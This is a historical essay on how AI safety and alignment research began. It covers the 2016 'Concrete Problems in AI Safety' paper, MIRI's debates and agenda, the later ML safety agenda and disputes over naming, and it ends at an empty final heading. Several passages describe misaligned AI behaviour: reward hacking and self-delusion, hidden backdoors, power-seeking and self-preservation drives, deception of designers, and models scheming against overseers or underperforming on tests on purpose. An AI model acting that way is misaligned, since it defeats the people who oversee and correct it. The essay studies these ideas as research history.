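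The third group covers bad behaviour that comes from learning with too little data or the wrong data, even though the objective is correct. In the example of safe exploration, a robot experimenting with mopping puts a wet mop in an electrical socket. In the example of robustness to distributional shift, a robot that has never seen a pet tries to wash one with soap. Some of the suggested remedies were already familiar. For example, letting an agent explore freely only where it can recover from any mistake is close to Moldovan and Abbeel's idea.

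Earlier research covered some of the five problems more than others. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes safe exploration as arguably the most studied and says that distributional shift also had a large literature. It found less earlier work on side effects and reward hacking, and it describes its own suggestions as preliminary. Adversarial examples, probably the most striking robustness result of the period, are not one of the five problems. The paper discusses them mainly as a way for an agent to fool a learned reward function, and it places attacks by outsiders under security, a related field. A history that traces the paper directly to robustness research is therefore convincing for only two of the five problems, safe exploration and distributional shift.

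When Olah announced the paper on Google's research blog on 22 June 2016, he dismissed most earlier discussion of safety risks as speculative, but added that machine-learning researchers had "already thought quite a bit about most of these problems". He didn't name anyone in either group. A reader could easily conclude that AI safety had consisted of speculation until engineers started working on it.

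"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is more careful. It acknowledges the public debate about misspecified objectives in superintelligent agents, but argues that people can discuss accidents productively without such extreme scenarios. Olah also called the five problems "minor issues today", important mainly for future systems. He and his co-authors expected the problems to grow as reinforcement learning improved, agents worked in more complicated settings, and people gave them more control. They were not responding to a wave of accidents. Their expectation was also a forecast, though a much more modest one than an intelligence explosion.

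### From five problems to four

Five years later Schulman and Steinhardt, two of the six authors, wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* with Dan Hendrycks and Nicholas Carlini. They presented it as a revised and expanded list, changed the name of the subject from AI safety to ML safety, and replaced the cleaning robot's five problems with four broad areas.

Robustness now included adversarial attacks as well as rare events. One example of a rare event is a stop sign that a car should ignore because it is printed on a shirt, or because a traffic officer is holding it upside down. A second area, monitoring, covered ways to notice that something is wrong with a model. One concern was a hidden backdoor, such as a face-recognition lock that opens for anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. Another was unplanned abilities. GPT-3, a language model, had learned arithmetic as it grew larger,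 though its developers had never explicitly trained it to.

Reward hacking and side effects moved into the alignment area, under the headings "proxy gaming" and "unintended consequences". Safe exploration and scalable oversight no longer had their own headings. The last area, systemic safety, was mostly new. Its aim was to use machine learning to improve the environment in which people run AI, for example by finding insecure code or giving leaders better forecasts in a crisis.

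Hendrycks and his co-authors defended early safety work with engineering examples that require no knowledge of Yudkowsky. They cited a report for the US Department of Defense which found that about 75% of the most critical safety decisions happen early in development. They also cited the internet, whose designers did not plan for security, and Boeing's 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people.

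The agenda still includes some of the older concerns. It proposes research on detecting unintended goals such as self-preservation and power-seeking, which Omohundro called drives. It also notes that sociopaths are intelligent and morally aware, and that this knowledge doesn't necessarily make them act morally. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows the same reply to Davis. So by 2021 an agenda from within machine learning, written in language suited to a grant application, covered much of what Bostrom had written about.

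Later work adopted the regrouping. For example, *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) lists systemic safety, monitoring, robustness and alignment as key approaches to making AI systems safe and secure.

The oldest of these problems, which Amodei and colleagues described in 2016, was still being researched in 2026. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), importance weighting is widely used, but much of the research assumes either that the weights have a fixed upper limit or that researchers know them exactly. Both assumptions can fail in the example above, where the largest weight rose from 8 to 800 as type B became rarer, and a developer would normally have to estimate both shares. This evidence covers only one method for one kind of shift, and the rest of the agenda has had to deal with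 far more capable models. Hendrycks and his co-authors were judging the systems of 2021 when they wrote that defences against adversarial attacks were struggling to keep up. They also called the severity of automated hacking speculative, which is now out of date.

### Why researchers could join

This story credits many people. The six researchers who wrote the 2016 paper get the most credit, and some goes to people in Berkeley, Madrid, Tokyo and Berlin who presented their results as contributions to robotics or statistics. There is some continuity, since Goodfellow and Szegedy worked on both of the early papers on adversarial examples, and Schulman and Steinhardt helped write both agendas. But nobody in the earlier groups needed to believe they were starting a field called AI safety, and a historian who gives them that role does so in retrospect.

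The story best explains how the field could recruit machine-learning researchers. A doctoral student in 2015 could take a standard dataset of digits, run Goodfellow and colleagues' attack, and report whether a new defence lowered the error rate. Reviewers already knew how to judge such a paper. The five problems that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016 had the same appeal. Their paper also said that progress on learning from limited rewards would probably help reinforcement learning whether or not it mattered for safety.

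A reasonable objection is that if the work is useful anyway, companies and universities would probably have done it without the word "safety", so counting it as the growth of a new field may be little more than relabelling. Hendrycks and his co-authors partly answered this by saying they would concentrate on cases where greater capability could be expected to reduce safety, or where a safety problem was about to get harder. That gives the field a subject of its own, but researchers then have to choose problems by predicting what future systems will be like.

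The story is weakest on why the 2016 list contains these five problems, since earlier research accounts well for only two of them. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests that side effects and reward hacking had received little study because they become serious only with complex environments and sophisticated agents. That is a good reason to study them, but it doesn't explain how six machine-learning researchers began worrying about sophisticated agents.

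## Was the 2016 paper a new beginning or a translation of earlier work?

Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, two of the six people who wrote the 2016 paper, had argued about such agents with Yudkowsky in 2013. At the time, Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science at Stanford and Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, called the meeting that October. He told Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, that he often talked with his friends Steinhardt and Amodei about how bad the institute's strategy seemed. MIRI (2014) published a list of the disagreements and described all three critics as members of the effective altruism community, which tries to work out how to do the most good.

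### Arguments with MIRI

Yudkowsky described an AI that is meant to make people happy but maximises the number of smiling faces, and so fills the universe with them. In 2013 Steinhardt and Amodei found this class of failure implausible. Less than three years later they published the example of a robot that earns reward for using bleach and pours it down the drain. In both cases the designer picks a measure that usually accompanies the real goal, and the machine raises the measure without achieving the goal. But wasted bleach is far easier to believe in than a universe full of smiling faces, and Steinhardt and Amodei may have objected to the scale of the disaster rather than to the mechanism.

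The transcript, which MIRI (2014) also published, covers distributional shift as well. In it, Yudkowsky worries about a system that works 10,000 times in simulation and then runs once in the real world. He says the real-world run is "not an independent draw from the same relevant distribution". He describes the problem correctly, but Steinhardt and Amodei didn't need to learn it from him, since statisticians had been publishing on it for years.

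They also disagreed about how to interest academics. Steinhardt and Amodei thought a description in ordinary English would be enough, because academics know how to formalise a problem once they understand it. Yudkowsky expected MIRI would have to get a problem 50% or even 80% solved before handing it to anyone. Amodei and Karnofsky thought rallying people behind safety was fairly easy, while Yudkowsky thought it was hard.

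Steinhardt went further in a conversation with Muehlhauser in January 2014, which MIRI (2014) published in paraphrase. He said he would motivate AI safety with the bad outcomes of poorly engineered systems and people's growing reliance on autonomous ones. He recommended thinking about a sliding scale of complexity, from the systems of the day to those a few decades away, to turn one very hard problem into a series of increasingly difficult ones. He added that people "tend to work on what they can evaluate". Muehlhauser had already drafted something similar under the title "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but some people feared that it would steer researchers towards work of little value.

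This was most of the plan of *Concrete Problems*, more than two years before it appeared, and Steinhardt offered it as advice on how MIRI could reach other researchers. His advice is the best evidence that the paper was a translation. But he disagreed with the orthogonality thesis, doubted that decision theory was relevant, and said one could think the problem important without sharing MIRI's views on self-improving AI, so he wasn't trying to put MIRI's beliefs in more acceptable words. He also conceded that work on the easier problems might turn out to be entirely different in character from work on the hard ones, in which case researchers could make steady progress on cleaning robots while learning little about superintelligence.

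### Common ground in 2015

Both groups could support the open letter of January 2015, which a researcher could sign without believing in an intelligence explosion. Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark wrote the accompanying document, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015). Its summary starts with the "unprecedented benefits" that AI might bring, and the research it suggests ranges from economics and law to computer security and formal verification (mathematically proving that a program meets its specification).

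The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, then funded research with $10 million from Musk, who had recommended *Superintelligence*. Amodei and colleagues report that one of them, Paul Christiano, had a grant from the institute's first funding programme. Money given out of concern about superintelligence therefore helped to fund a paper in which they ask readers to set superintelligence aside.

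### What the paper says about its predecessors

*Concrete Problems* nevertheless distances itself from the earlier writers. In the introduction, Amodei and colleagues cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as an example of the public focus on extreme scenarios, and write that invoking these can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They cite two critics in support. One is Ernest Davis, whose review of the book had drawn a reply from MIRI the year before.

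"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" has a section on related efforts near the end, which groups Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI under the heading "Futurist Community". It says that MIRI had studied the safety of very advanced AI "at a more philosophical level" and had not yet focused much on modern machine learning. The paper describes its own focus as empirical.

In the same paragraph, the researchers admit that MIRI had also studied three of the paper's topics: wireheading, counterfactual reasoning (asking what would have happened if things had been different) and environmental embedding. Environmental embedding is the problem that something physical, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, has to compute an agent's reward, so an agent that can act widely enough could tamper with it. The researchers cite five MIRI papers in this paragraph, but none of them in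 their detailed discussion of these topics.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* acknowledges its authors' own informal writing more openly. It names Christiano's blog *AI Control* and a 2015 blog post by Steinhardt on long-term and short-term challenges in AI safety as inspirations for parts of the paper.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also thanks 29 people by name. They include Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI, and Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute. Daniel Dewey and Nick Beckstead had worked at the institute before moving to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that Karnofsky led. Marcello Herreshoff had written a paper on mathematical logic with Yudkowsky and Christiano. But the list also includes Ian Goodfellow and Wojciech Zaremba, who did early work on adversarial examples, and Jeff Dean, who led Google Brain. Acknowledgements are much better evidence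 of who talked to whom than of who contributed which idea.

The connections were still close. When Karnofsky recommended the new paper on Open Philanthropy's website, he disclosed that four of the people who wrote it were "friends and technical advisors" of his organisation. Christiano had done research with MIRI. When Karnofsky asked at the 2013 meeting what Christiano was working on, Muehlhauser answered that he was developing a mathematical result from one of the institute's workshops.

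In an August 2016 podcast interview for the Future of Life Institute, *Transcript* (Conn, 2016), Amodei said his interest in AI safety started at work, with speech recognisers that did well on clean recordings but terribly on accented speech. Google's photo software had also labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. When he looked for earlier research, he found papers on parts of the problem scattered across largely unrelated fields, and many were out of date.

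He then described "another stream", the work of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, which he had known for a while and found thought-provoking. He wanted to work in a "middle space" between the two. He thought problems like reward hacking, in a system more powerful than people, would produce Bostrom's scenarios. He called his disagreement with those who worried about such scenarios tactical. He wanted problems he could test, so that each result would guide the next attempt.

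This is the most direct testimony about where the paper came from, and it supports neither founding story on its own. Amodei told the interviewer that he had been in AI for "a couple of years", but did not mention that he had debated Friendly AI with Yudkowsky before that. Perhaps he meant that speech recognition had turned a topic of conversation into a research interest. Either way, the machine-learning story is wrong if it implies that he first heard of the danger as an engineer.

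### What the references show

By a rough count, 14 of the paper's 170 references, or about 8%, are futurist works. Amodei and colleagues list eleven of these under "Futurist Community", and the other three are by writers they list there. Only four of the 14 appear in the sections on the five problems. The rest appear in the introduction or the section on related efforts.

In the table, a work that the paper cites for two problems counts once for each.

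| Problem | Earlier sources for the problem | Main sources for possible solutions | Works cited | Futurist works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Stuart Armstrong's 2012 post on reduced impact; the "frame problem" in knowledge representation | Control theory, transfer learning, information theory, research on off switches | 12 | 2 |
| Reward hacking | Theory of wireheading; evolved circuits; feedback loops in advertising; Goodhart's law from economics | Adversarial training, computer security, learning rewards from demonstrations | 26 | 2 |
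| Scalable oversight | An essay by Christiano | Learning to predict rewards, learning from weak hints, hierarchical reinforcement learning | 10 | 0 |
| Safe exploration | Two surveys, one by García and Fernández | Risk-sensitive learning, demonstrations, staying where mistakes are reversible | 17 | 0 |
| Distributional shift | Statistics and machine learning on changing data | Importance weighting, econometrics, causal inference | 63 | 0 |

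The problems of safe exploration and distributional shift rest on machine-learning research, with no futurist work among their sources. For the two problems about wrong objectives, the questions rest on rationalist work, but the proposed answers do not.

Side effects are the clearest case. Amodei and colleagues credit only one earlier discussion of the problem itself, a post by Armstrong, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, although they mention a resemblance to the frame problem. They draw mostly on other fields for solutions. One suggestion uses "empowerment", a measure from information theory of how precisely an agent's actions can control its future. Researchers usually reward agents for having more empowerment, but the paper considers penalising them for it.

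It then explains why this would fail. Suppose an agent can press a button that cuts off electricity to a million houses. The choice between pressing and not pressing carries log₂ 2 = 1 bit of information, so the measure counts the button as very little influence. This tool from machine learning did not yet fit the question, which came from Oxford.

For reward hacking, the count depends heavily on how one classifies a third group, researchers who study artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with abilities as broad as a person's. The paper defines reward hacking as a generalisation of wireheading, and much of the theory it cites on wireheading comes from this group. These researchers did not specialise in robustness, and most were not part of the rationalist community. Some of them published at the conference series where Omohundro had presented his chess robot. Adding six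 of their papers to the futurist group raises that group's share of the reward-hacking citations from 2 of 26 to 8 of 26, and its share of the whole list from 8% to about 12%.

Translation could mean turning a thought experiment from one of those papers into a practical test. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined ideal agents with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own perceptions so that it appears to be earning reward. Amodei and colleagues propose attaching the box to ordinary reinforcement learning environments, or building simulations in which an agent could discover something like it, and then testing which learning methods keep the agent from using it.

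The central proposal in the scalable oversight section draws heavily on Christiano's essay, which is cited in a footnote and not in the numbered references. The section's ten numbered references are all to machine-learning work, so a historian who counted only those would miss its most important source.

That is a general weakness of the method. The section on distributional shift accounts for about half of the works cited for the five problems, partly because it had so much literature to review. A statistics paper from 1949 counts as much as the post that raised the problem of side effects. The method can also miss influences. The paper suggests making agents indifferent to certain variables, such as the contents of their own reward function, without giving a source. It cites Armstrong's 2010 report *Utility indifference* only in the paragraph on futurists. The references include nothing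 by Omohundro, and they omit the paper on the shutdown button by Soares and colleagues.

"Translation" fairly describes the 2016 paper's treatment of side effects and part of its treatment of reward hacking, but it fits safe exploration and distributional shift poorly, because there the researchers were reviewing their own field. The material on oversight came from Christiano, who belonged to both communities.

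### MIRI moves towards machine learning

Christiano's ideas also influenced MIRI. On 4 May 2016, seven weeks before *Concrete Problems* appeared, MIRI (2016) announced a research programme on the safety of systems resembling current machine learning. Half of its research team would spend most of their time on it for at least a year. MIRI credited Yudkowsky and Christiano with many of the initial ideas and thanked Olah, Amodei and Steinhardt for discussion. Four of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems* therefore had some part in MIRI's agenda before their own paper came out.

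*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), published in July, sets out the full agenda, which covers eight problems. MIRI's post introducing it, *New paper* (2016), includes a chart that matches four of them, sometimes roughly, to problems in *Concrete Problems*. Impact measures correspond to side effects, informed oversight to scalable oversight, goals about the real environment to reward hacking, and the detection of ambiguous cases to distributional shift. The chart has no match for safe exploration, the remaining problem in *Concrete Problems*.

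Four of MIRI's problems have no counterpart either. One is to build systems without incentives to deceive their operators or compete for resources, which is almost the same worry Omohundro had. Another is to teach a machine concepts that exclude strange borderline cases. For example, a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty should not count the cat as food.

The shared problem of ambiguous cases shows how differently the two groups worked. Taylor and colleagues use an old parable about a network trained to tell American tanks from Soviet ones. It did very well, but researchers then noticed that all the pictures of Soviet tanks were taken on sunny days and all the American ones on cloudy days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Taylor and colleagues want a classifier that would detect that its examples don't settle which difference matters, and ask which one does.

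In *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk she later published on MIRI's website, Taylor explains one approach, called "Knows What It Knows" learning. The learner receives cases one at a time. For each case, it either estimates the probability that the answer is yes or outputs "don't know" and receives the label. It fails if any estimate is wrong by more than a fixed amount ε. The learner keeps every model that has fitted the data so far, gives an estimate when the models agree to within ε, and requests the label when they don't.

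Suppose the learner starts with four models that give only yes or no answers, one of them is correct, and the labels contain no errors. Whenever the models disagree, the learner asks for a label, which rules out at least one of them. It therefore asks at most three questions and never answers wrongly. Noisy labels require more questions. The larger difficulty is that the correct model has to be among the original four, and Taylor admits that the real universe won't be in any learner's set of hypotheses.

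*Concrete Problems* cites the same method as one line of research among many. It suggests an experiment with a speech recogniser that reports its confidence accurately on noisy recordings, but such a system may still make mistakes. Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees that a system would make no significant mistakes after a certain period, so a method that includes the right answer in its set of options 95% of the time was not good enough for them.

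MIRI said the wider difference was in where to start. *Concrete Problems* starts with the long-term problems that are easiest to connect to existing research. MIRI's older programme, which it now called agent foundations, consists of mathematical and philosophical research on idealised agents and starts with the problems that researchers understand least. Steinhardt's warning applies here too, since neither starting point guarantees that the two lines of work will eventually connect.

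Taylor reasonably thought that people could be more confident in their direction when relatively independent approaches reach similar conclusions. The overlap between these two lists is weak confirmation, though, because Christiano helped write one and, according to Taylor and colleagues, conversations with him inspired some of the topics in the other.

### How people received the paper

MIRI welcomed *Concrete Problems* rather than treating it as a rival. Its July 2016 newsletter called the proposal "very promising". Krakovna praised the paper for choosing problems that mattered for both near-term and long-term safety.

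The paper got much less attention on LessWrong. The post *[LINK] Concrete problems in AI safety* reproduces Google's announcement and drew a handful of comments. One reader was pleased that the robots' failures didn't resemble the *Terminator* films, because people might then discuss them more seriously. The conversation soon moved to whether anyone could keep a superintelligence inside a sandbox. A single thread can't represent a whole community, but its readers evidently didn't think their field had just begun.

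The reception among sceptics was newer. Amodei told Conn that Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who had often dismissed long-term worries about AI, had said of the group, "These are the right people asking the right questions." Etzioni had co-written the 1994 paper on Asimov's law that *Concrete Problems* cites, so he did not object to safety as a subject. Amodei thought many doubters had found the long-term risk too vague to work on. He and Steinhardt had predicted in 2013 that a clear description in English would be enough to interest academics, and this first response supported their view over Yudkowsky's.

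### Speculation, then rigour?

The combined story explains much of this evidence. Roytburg and Miller tell it in a paragraph that starts with philosophers and moves to *Concrete Problems*. Burden et al. tell it at length and divide it into three eras: speculation before 2000, reasoning about ideal agents from then until *Superintelligence*, and experiments on real systems after the book and the success of deep learning attracted money and researchers.

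In the third era that Burden et al. describe, researchers also question earlier ideas. Burden et al. cite Ben Garfinkel's objection to the argument that most possible goals would lead a machine to seek power. Most possible arrangements of an aeroplane's windows leave at least one open, yet aeroplanes fly with their windows closed because designers don't choose at random. Engineers might likewise reject designs that seek power. Burden et al. think this objection weakens the old argument without refuting it, since a deceptive machine could hide from its designers that it seeks power.

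Their chapter never mentions *Concrete Problems*, although it discusses later research by Amodei, Christiano and Olah and describes tests for side effects, reward hacking and safe exploration, three of the paper's five problems. A reader would learn that the field became experimental but not that anyone had published a plan for it. The chapter may omit the paper because it focuses on existential risk, while the paper presents its problems as practical ones.

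Burden et al. summarise the whole history as a development from "pure speculation into a rigorous, academic discipline". Olah told a similar story when he announced *Concrete Problems*, but he and Burden et al. disagree about which work was speculative. Burden et al. date the rigour from the decision theory of the 2000s, while the discussion that Olah called speculative included that period. Both can be right only if they mean different things by rigour.

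If rigour means careful definitions and proofs, Olah's version is unfair to MIRI. MIRI had already asked for problems that "are concrete and admit immediate progress" in its earlier *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, which it supported with six technical papers on subjects such as corrigibility and reasoning about mathematical statements not yet proved. *Concrete Problems* contains much less mathematics than some of these papers. Burden et al. are unfair in a different way, because their history does not account for Moldovan and Abbeel's proofs about exploring robots, which were also rigorous by this standard and came two years before the end of the supposedly theoretical era.

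The criticism of the earlier rationalist work is fair if rigour means testing ideas on working systems, because nobody had tested the chess robot or the paperclip maximiser. Some of the writers knew what was missing. Armstrong, for example, titled his 2012 post *The mathematics of reduced impact: help needed*.

But *Concrete Problems* didn't report any experiments either. It proposed them and left others to run them. According to Burden et al., Leike and colleagues built simple grid worlds in 2017 to test for faults including side effects, reward hacking and unsafe exploration, and the leading algorithms of the time performed very poorly.

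## What do the names "AI safety" and "AI alignment" show about the field's origins?

The two research agendas of summer 2016 covered several of the same problems but used different names for the subject. Amodei and colleagues put "AI safety" in their title, and a month later Taylor and colleagues put "alignment" in theirs. People who worried about machines far more capable than humans had already used both terms.

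### Friendly AI and safety engineering

The oldest label, "Friendly AI", came from the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky wrote about the idea in 2001, and KurzweilAI's *What is Friendly AI?* (2001) presented it to general readers as the opposite of the machines in *The Matrix* and *Terminator*. The name describes a kind of machine rather than a field of study, and other researchers probably found it awkward to adopt because it was so closely tied to one institute.

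According to the encyclopedia article *AI safety*, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, introduced the term "AI safety engineering" at a conference in 2011, where he listed earlier failures of AI systems. His term sounded more like the name of a profession. In *Artificial intelligence safety engineering*, he argued that researchers should stop trying to get machines to make ethical decisions and create a science of safety engineering instead. He challenged them to build systems that could prove they were safe even while repeatedly improving themselves.

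Engineers would recognise the term "safety engineering", but the self-improving machine was the problem the Singularity Institute worked on. Yampolskiy also had a direct link to the institute, because Joshua Fox, his co-author on the related paper *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, worked there. That paper called for systems with "human-friendly values". Despite the phrase "safety engineering" in these titles, the work did not originate in ordinary engineering.

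The University of Louisville's *Heading off catastrophe* (2025) credits Yampolskiy with having "literally coined" the term "AI safety". The evidence for this is weaker than for the longer phrase, because "AI" and "safety" are such common words that several people could have combined them independently, and because the university has an interest in crediting its own professor.

### Where "alignment" came from

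In the LessWrong thread *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, the researcher davidad traces "AI alignment" to the phrase "the value alignment problem" in a November 2014 essay by Stuart Russell. By this account, Rob Bensinger of MIRI picked up the phrase, Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015, and Christiano used it in 2016.

People in another thread, *When was the term AI alignment coined*, remember it a little differently. One, writing as a member of MIRI, recalls that Russell suggested the word to the institute in 2014, before anyone used it publicly. In drafts of their research agenda, MIRI's staff were still writing "Friendly AI" on 23 October and had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November. They left out "value" so that readers wouldn't think the whole problem was teaching a machine human values.

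Another contributor asked Russell about this at an event, and he said he hadn't coined the name. He may have meant only the shorter phrase. He may also have borrowed the longer one, "value alignment", which davidad found in a 2002 conference paper by Shapiro and Shachter. But hardly anyone had cited that paper, and davidad doesn't claim to know whether Russell had read it.

Russell and the writers in the rationalist story clearly borrowed from each other, whoever first thought of the word "alignment". MIRI apparently took the word from Russell, a leading AI professor, and he took up an argument from outside mainstream machine learning. In a 2015 answer for the website Edge, he credited Omohundro and Bostrom, among others, with explaining why mismatched values become dangerous as machines grow more capable. He then gave a "much more immediate reason" to study the problem, which was that domestic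 robots and self-driving cars would need to share many human values.

The name "AI alignment" became popular later, in 2018 by Davidad's account, when Rohin Shah started a newsletter about alignment in April and the AI Alignment Forum opened in July. Russell gradually came to prefer the word "control". Davidad concludes that nearly every current use of "AI alignment", including those at OpenAI and DeepMind, descends at least partly from MIRI.

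### Was "AI safety" a bid for respectability?

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who helped to start the British government's AI Safety Institute, writes in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* that people worried about existential risk adopted the name "AI safety" around 2015. He thinks they were trying to make their subject legitimate by widening it to include problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing, and he gives *Concrete Problems* as an example of this effort.

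Krueger thinks the effort partly succeeded but also diluted the term "AI safety". When he joined the institute, Yarin Gal, who also directed research there, described his field as AI safety but did not apply the label "AI existential safety" to himself. Krueger says people had popularised that label to counter this dilution.

This is one participant's recollection, and he offers the motive as his interpretation. Some of it fits other evidence. Steinhardt had advised MIRI in January 2014 to motivate safety by pointing to poorly engineered systems, although he was discussing how to explain the problem, not what to call it. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, reports that for most of the previous decade the term belonged to a small group concerned about largely theoretical catastrophes. Krueger also remembers people dividing "short-term" from "long-term"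 safety. The Future of Life Institute advertised its 2016 interview, *Concrete Problems In AI Safety With Dario Amodei And Seth Baum*, in almost those words.

Other evidence counts against him. Yampolskiy had already discussed past failures and self-improving machines under one heading in 2011, so the combination was not new in 2015. Amodei gave a different reason for working on small failures, namely that he could test his ideas on them. The broader subject may have gained respect without anyone broadening it for that purpose.

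Critch and Krueger gave both kinds of explanation in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). They observed that most work relevant to human survival also helps with smaller problems, so researchers tend to describe it in terms of those problems "for the sake of concreteness". They added that science-fiction treatments of existential risk had deterred some academics. Krueger later repeated the concern about respectability but said less about concreteness.

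Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, rejects the idea that AI safety began as a narrow subject. She told Albergotti that the foundational work came from academic researchers and companies' trust and safety teams, and that it "always included a broad definition of safety". In her view, people who wanted to restrict the term to advanced systems were changing its meaning. Her account is another founding story with different founders, but it is more convincing as a history of the work than of the phrase "AI safety", because Albergotti also reports that people studying algorithmic bias and surveillance had until recently seen themselves as working in entirely separate fields.

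Yudkowsky suspected the opposite manoeuvre, guessing that people working on AI bias were broadening every term for preventing extinction in order to end that work. Each camp therefore accuses the other of taking its word. Krueger's claim that the meaning widened is well supported, but he cites no letter or meeting from 2015 in which someone proposed the name and gave a reason for it, so his claim about motive is plausible but unproved.

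### Existential safety, ML safety and AI security

The case that the choice was deliberate is stronger for 2020, because Krueger was one of the people who made that choice. Critch and Krueger distinguished existential safety from the safety of the AI systems then in use, which they judged too limited to threaten humanity's survival. They still saw the two as related. A technique that makes a self-driving car safer might also work on much more powerful systems. If it didn't, people who relied on it could have a false sense of security. They also thought that fairness and accountability, which people often didn't count as safety problems, might come to affect humanity's survival once AI had much more influence.

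They gave a practical reason for concentrating on extinction. It is a fairly concrete outcome, and almost everyone agrees it would be bad. Critch later used the new term in *Some AI research areas*, where he rated branches of AI research by their relevance to existential safety. Burden et al. have since applied the term to a history that starts with Turing, long before anyone used it.

"ML safety" is best known from the 2021 agenda by Hendrycks and his co-authors, but a blogger had already used the term in June 2018, in *The Need for ML Safety Researchers*. The blogger complained of a communication gap between philosophers such as Bostrom, who were thinking about existential risk, and machine-learning researchers, who mostly wanted to design the best new system for some benchmark. So someone responding to Bostrom's concerns was an early user of even the label that sounds most like robustness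 research.

By 2024 some people in the industry feared that "AI safety" had become too broad. One person at a meeting of a White House advisory committee told Albergotti about a worry that the term would become synonymous with what conservatives call "woke AI". Krueger believes that the Trump administration and technology interests used this association to dismiss concerns ranging from unemployment to extinction, and that this led to "some rebranding as 'AI security'". Britain's AI Safety Institute, where Krueger had worked, became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

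### How "alignment" acquired three meanings

The term "alignment", which MIRI adopted in 2014, also widened in meaning. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger says people invented it for the hard technical part of existential safety, which is building a system that its users can trust not to act against them. Many AI researchers doubted that this was a real problem until OpenAI built the language model GPT-3.

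In Krueger's example, a user gives GPT-3 a short list of French translations: "Strawberry" with "Fraise" beside it, "Orange" with "Orange", and "Apple" with nothing. GPT-3 would probably add "Pomme". It could translate, but it didn't reliably follow a plain instruction to do so, because developers had trained it only to predict text. They had to train it further to make it a convenient product, and they called this further training alignment.

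Researchers then began using "alignment" for getting language models to do what people want. Krueger would reserve the word for getting a model to *want* to do what people want, since a model can also fail through ignorance. He also objects that developers call a model aligned when they mean only that it seems aligned to them. He calls finding out whether it really is aligned the assurance problem, and thinks this separate task may be harder.

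Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) give much the same history in *Position*, a conceptual paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They write that the noun phrase "AI alignment" first appears around 2016, in work by Yudkowsky, Christiano, and Taylor and colleagues on preventing advanced AI from taking over. They cite MIRI's 2014 agenda for earlier uses of the word, so their date doesn't conflict with the MIRI drafts. Academics and companies adopted the phrase over the next few years.

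Jha and colleagues separate three concepts by asking what people are trying to align, and with what.

| Concept | What people try to align | What they try to align it with |
|---|---|---|
| Task Reliability | Behaviour that developers can measure | The developers' intentions |
| Social Judiciousness | AI systems in the settings where people use them | A moral or social standard from outside |
| Takeover Avoidance | The goals of very advanced systems | Goals that don't lead to a takeover |

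A video site's recommender that gets as many clicks as its developers hoped is aligned in the first sense, but it is misaligned in the second if it also makes viewers addicted or polarised. The third sense concerns a system that pursues harmful goals of its own and may hide them until people can no longer interfere.

Progress on one of these can set back another. For example, language models sometimes "hallucinate", meaning they state false things as fact, and a researcher worried about misinformation will want to reduce this. But Jha and colleagues point out that reducing hallucinations also makes a model more competent, and a model that better understands its own situation might be better at scheming against its overseers or deliberately underperforming on a test. For Takeover Avoidance, fewer hallucinations may therefore be undesirable unless developers add specific countermeasures.

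Jha and colleagues argue this point but don't measure it, and they leave it to later experiments to find out how often reducing hallucination increases the abilities that scheming requires. One could also reply that overseers learn more from a model that makes fewer things up. Jha and colleagues accept that some work, such as filtering training data, may help with both Social Judiciousness and Takeover Avoidance with little loss of Task Reliability, so they have shown that the aims can conflict but not that they usually do.

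They attribute the conflict to people fearing different harms, some from systems that are too competent at the wrong thing and others from systems that aren't competent enough. The two founding stories differ largely along this line. Omohundro's chess robot is dangerous because it pursues its goal so well, while a speech recogniser that fails on accents is bad at its job. Reward hacking complicates the division, because the cleaning robot that hides the mess is good at earning reward but not at cleaning. If a textbook uses "safety" or "alignment" for all of these, readers may not notice when it moves from one kind of danger to the other.

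### Engineers who already worked on safety

Safety engineers also used the term "AI safety", without taking it from either story. In the University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020), Francis Rhys Ward describes them as having long experience with real autonomous systems, including technologies that assist pilots. They set safety requirements for a system and gather evidence that it meets them, through testing, formal checks and expert knowledge. Ward had worked in York's programme on this subject before moving into research on how AI can learn human values.

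The second community he describes, the "longtermist" one, is newer and concerned with the consequences of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. He places *Concrete Problems* in this community, along with MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, and calls it a "seminal overview". So the central paper in the machine-learning story looked, to someone with a background in safety engineering, like part of the same movement as MIRI, the successor to the Singularity Institute.

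Catherine Olsson, a machine-learning engineer, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that AI safety was definitely not one field but, if anything, a community of people who liked to use the phrase. If so, the name affects who feels they belong, and people have argued over it. Nate Soares of MIRI, in *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe*, prefers "alignment" because "safety" can suggest that a harmless but useless machine would be good enough. The LessWrong post *Branding* recommends "AGI safety" because engineers, politicians and military leaders, it argues, respond well to the word "safety" and are puzzled by "alignment".

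### What a borrowed word can prove

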